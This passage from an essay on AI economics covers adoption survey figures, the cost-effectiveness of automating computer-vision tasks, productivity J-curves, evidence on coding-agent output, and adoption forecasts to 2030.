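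Use has grown since then. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put adoption at 54.6 per cent, 10 points higher than a year earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62 per cent for May 2026, but only a quarter of users, or about 16 per cent of those surveyed, said they used the tools every day.

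Workers have often adopted AI before their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms said they were using AI at the end of 2025, while 41 per cent of workers said in November that they used generative AI in their jobs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a firm can count as a user if only one of its workers uses AI.

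*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". It found users across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used the tools. The technology is equally available to people doing almost the same job, so part of the delay must come from differences in habits, skills or employers' rules. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are slow to change how they work, even though the number of people trying the technology grew faster than in their historical examples.

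### When is one task worth automating?

Firms decide task by task whether to automate, and a machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this happens in computer vision, the analysis of images by machine. They identified 420 tasks that people do mainly by looking, such as checking products for damage, from a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be. They used the answers to estimate the cost of building, running and maintaining an equally accurate deep-learning system for five years, and compared this with the pay of the workers it would replace.

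Their example of a small bakery shows how the comparison works. Checking ingredients takes up about 6 per cent of a baker's job. With five bakers on $48,000 a year, the most that a machine could save is

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

This saving is worth about $65,000 over five years at the study's 5 per cent discount rate. Engineering a custom system costs $1.77 million at the start and $243,000 a year afterwards, or about $2.9 million over the same period, not counting the bakery's spending on data or computation. The saving is also hard to collect, because 6 per cent of five jobs is less than a third of one job.

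Svanberg and colleagues found that vision tasks account for 1.6 per cent of pay in American businesses outside farming. Only 23 per cent of that pay, or about 0.4 per cent of the total, went to tasks that a firm could automate for less than it pays workers to do them. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* says that 80 per cent of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate, so cost ruled out far more of them than technical limits did.

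Cheaper foundation models would change the result less than one might expect, because the study's costs already assume that the firm adapts an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case in which an existing model was good enough and the firm paid only for a small engineering team. The share worth automating rose from 23 to 49 per cent. By the same arithmetic as before, a bare-bones system would still cost the bakery about $720,000, eleven times what it could save.

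Sharing one system among many firms makes a bigger difference. If a single system did each task for the whole American economy, 88 per cent of vision tasks, measured by pay, would be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because suppliers would have to persuade thousands of separate businesses to sign up, and many firms would not share the necessary data. They expected automation to spread mainly through falling costs. If systems got 50 per cent cheaper every year, half of vision tasks by pay would be worth automating by 2026. At 10 per cent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

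Their calculation does not fit a general model that anyone can use through a phone. Millions of customers already share such a model, and a baker who photographs a suspicious bag of flour needs no engineering team. The technical cost almost disappears, so the model's usefulness depends on whether photographing the flour is quicker than inspecting it. General models are less helpful for tasks that depend on private knowledge. One manufacturer in the study wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No outside developer would have enough labelled images of those parts, though a current model might manage by comparing the photographs with the firm's catalogue.

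High accuracy can still be expensive, because halving the error rate takes about 300 times as many training examples under the study's formula. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of relationship to work out how much of each task a firm should automate. In their model, firms often do best by automating the easy cases and leaving the rest to people. They estimated that firms acting alone could profitably automate work accounting for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks. This is lower than the earlier 23 per cent, but the two models measure costs and savings differently, so the drop doesn't show that automation has become less attractive. Agents and shared services raise the figure sharply in this model too.

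If Li and colleagues are right, a large majority of firms could end up using deep learning, but people would still do part of most of the tasks it is used for.

### Why use can grow faster than output

One reason for this is what Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around a new agent. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though the ten employees were building something valuable. Official statistics count their wages as a cost but do not count most of what they built as an investment. If output later rises to 120 units, productivity appears to jump for no reason. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

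Software is a good place to look for such delays, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions (named blocks of code) in the United States.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

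The effect became smaller at each later stage of production. Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and made 2.8 times as many commits. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that other people can install. The comparison was not randomised, and some developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check.

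They explain the pattern by how poorly extra code substitutes for human work such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where c is the amount of code, h is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. If c rises to 2.8 and h stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Output can grow further only if people do more of the later work or agents take it over.

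If the J-curve is right and reorganisation is temporarily holding back output, the missing output should appear within a few years without any new technical advance. If human review is the limit, the gap will persist until agents can check code well enough for people to trust them. The figures up to 2026 do not show which explanation is right, and part of the gap may simply reflect wordier code.

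A lack of customers may also limit the spread. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which can be valuable without anyone downloading it.

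Evidence for the wider economy is more favourable but less direct. Colajanni found that AI adoption in Europe goes together with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The method accounts for fixed differences, such as one country always being more productive than another, but it cannot rule out that businesses invest in AI when they are already doing well.

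### Forecasts to 2030

According to IT-Online, 52 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 20 per cent of all firms with at least ten. The large firms' rate was therefore 2.6 times the average, and the OECD projects that it could still be nearly 1.8 times the average by the end of the decade.

That projection implies that overall adoption will be at most about 56 per cent in 2030, because large firms' rate would be 1.8 times the average and cannot exceed 100 per cent. The slower European trend stays within this limit under any of the ceilings in the table, but the faster one does so only if the ceiling is around 60 per cent or less. In Germany the ratio had already fallen to about 2.0 in 2026. If it keeps falling at that pace, it will be below 1.8 well before 2030, and the OECD will have underestimated how quickly smaller firms catch up.

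In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from roughly 4 per cent in late 2024. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, that growth rate is almost the same as the slower European trend for firms, and AI would assist with half of all working hours in about 2036. That pace would be slow compared with forecasts of AGI by 2028, but faster than the electrification of factories.

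Developers can also slow the spread of AI by holding back new models, as some did in 2026 because of safety concerns. This probably has little effect on the number of firms that use AI, because older models stay available and are good enough for many common uses. The most common use among German adopters is marketing and sales, and scientists often work with models several years old. A six-month delay to every new model would probably move the dates in the table by no more than six months.

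Release delays matter more for agents because firms that want to hand over whole projects are still waiting for more reliable agents. The reason for a delay may affect customers more than the delay itself. If a developer announces that its newest agent is not safe to release, a firm already unsure about its legal position has more reason to wait, even if it would never have bought that agent.
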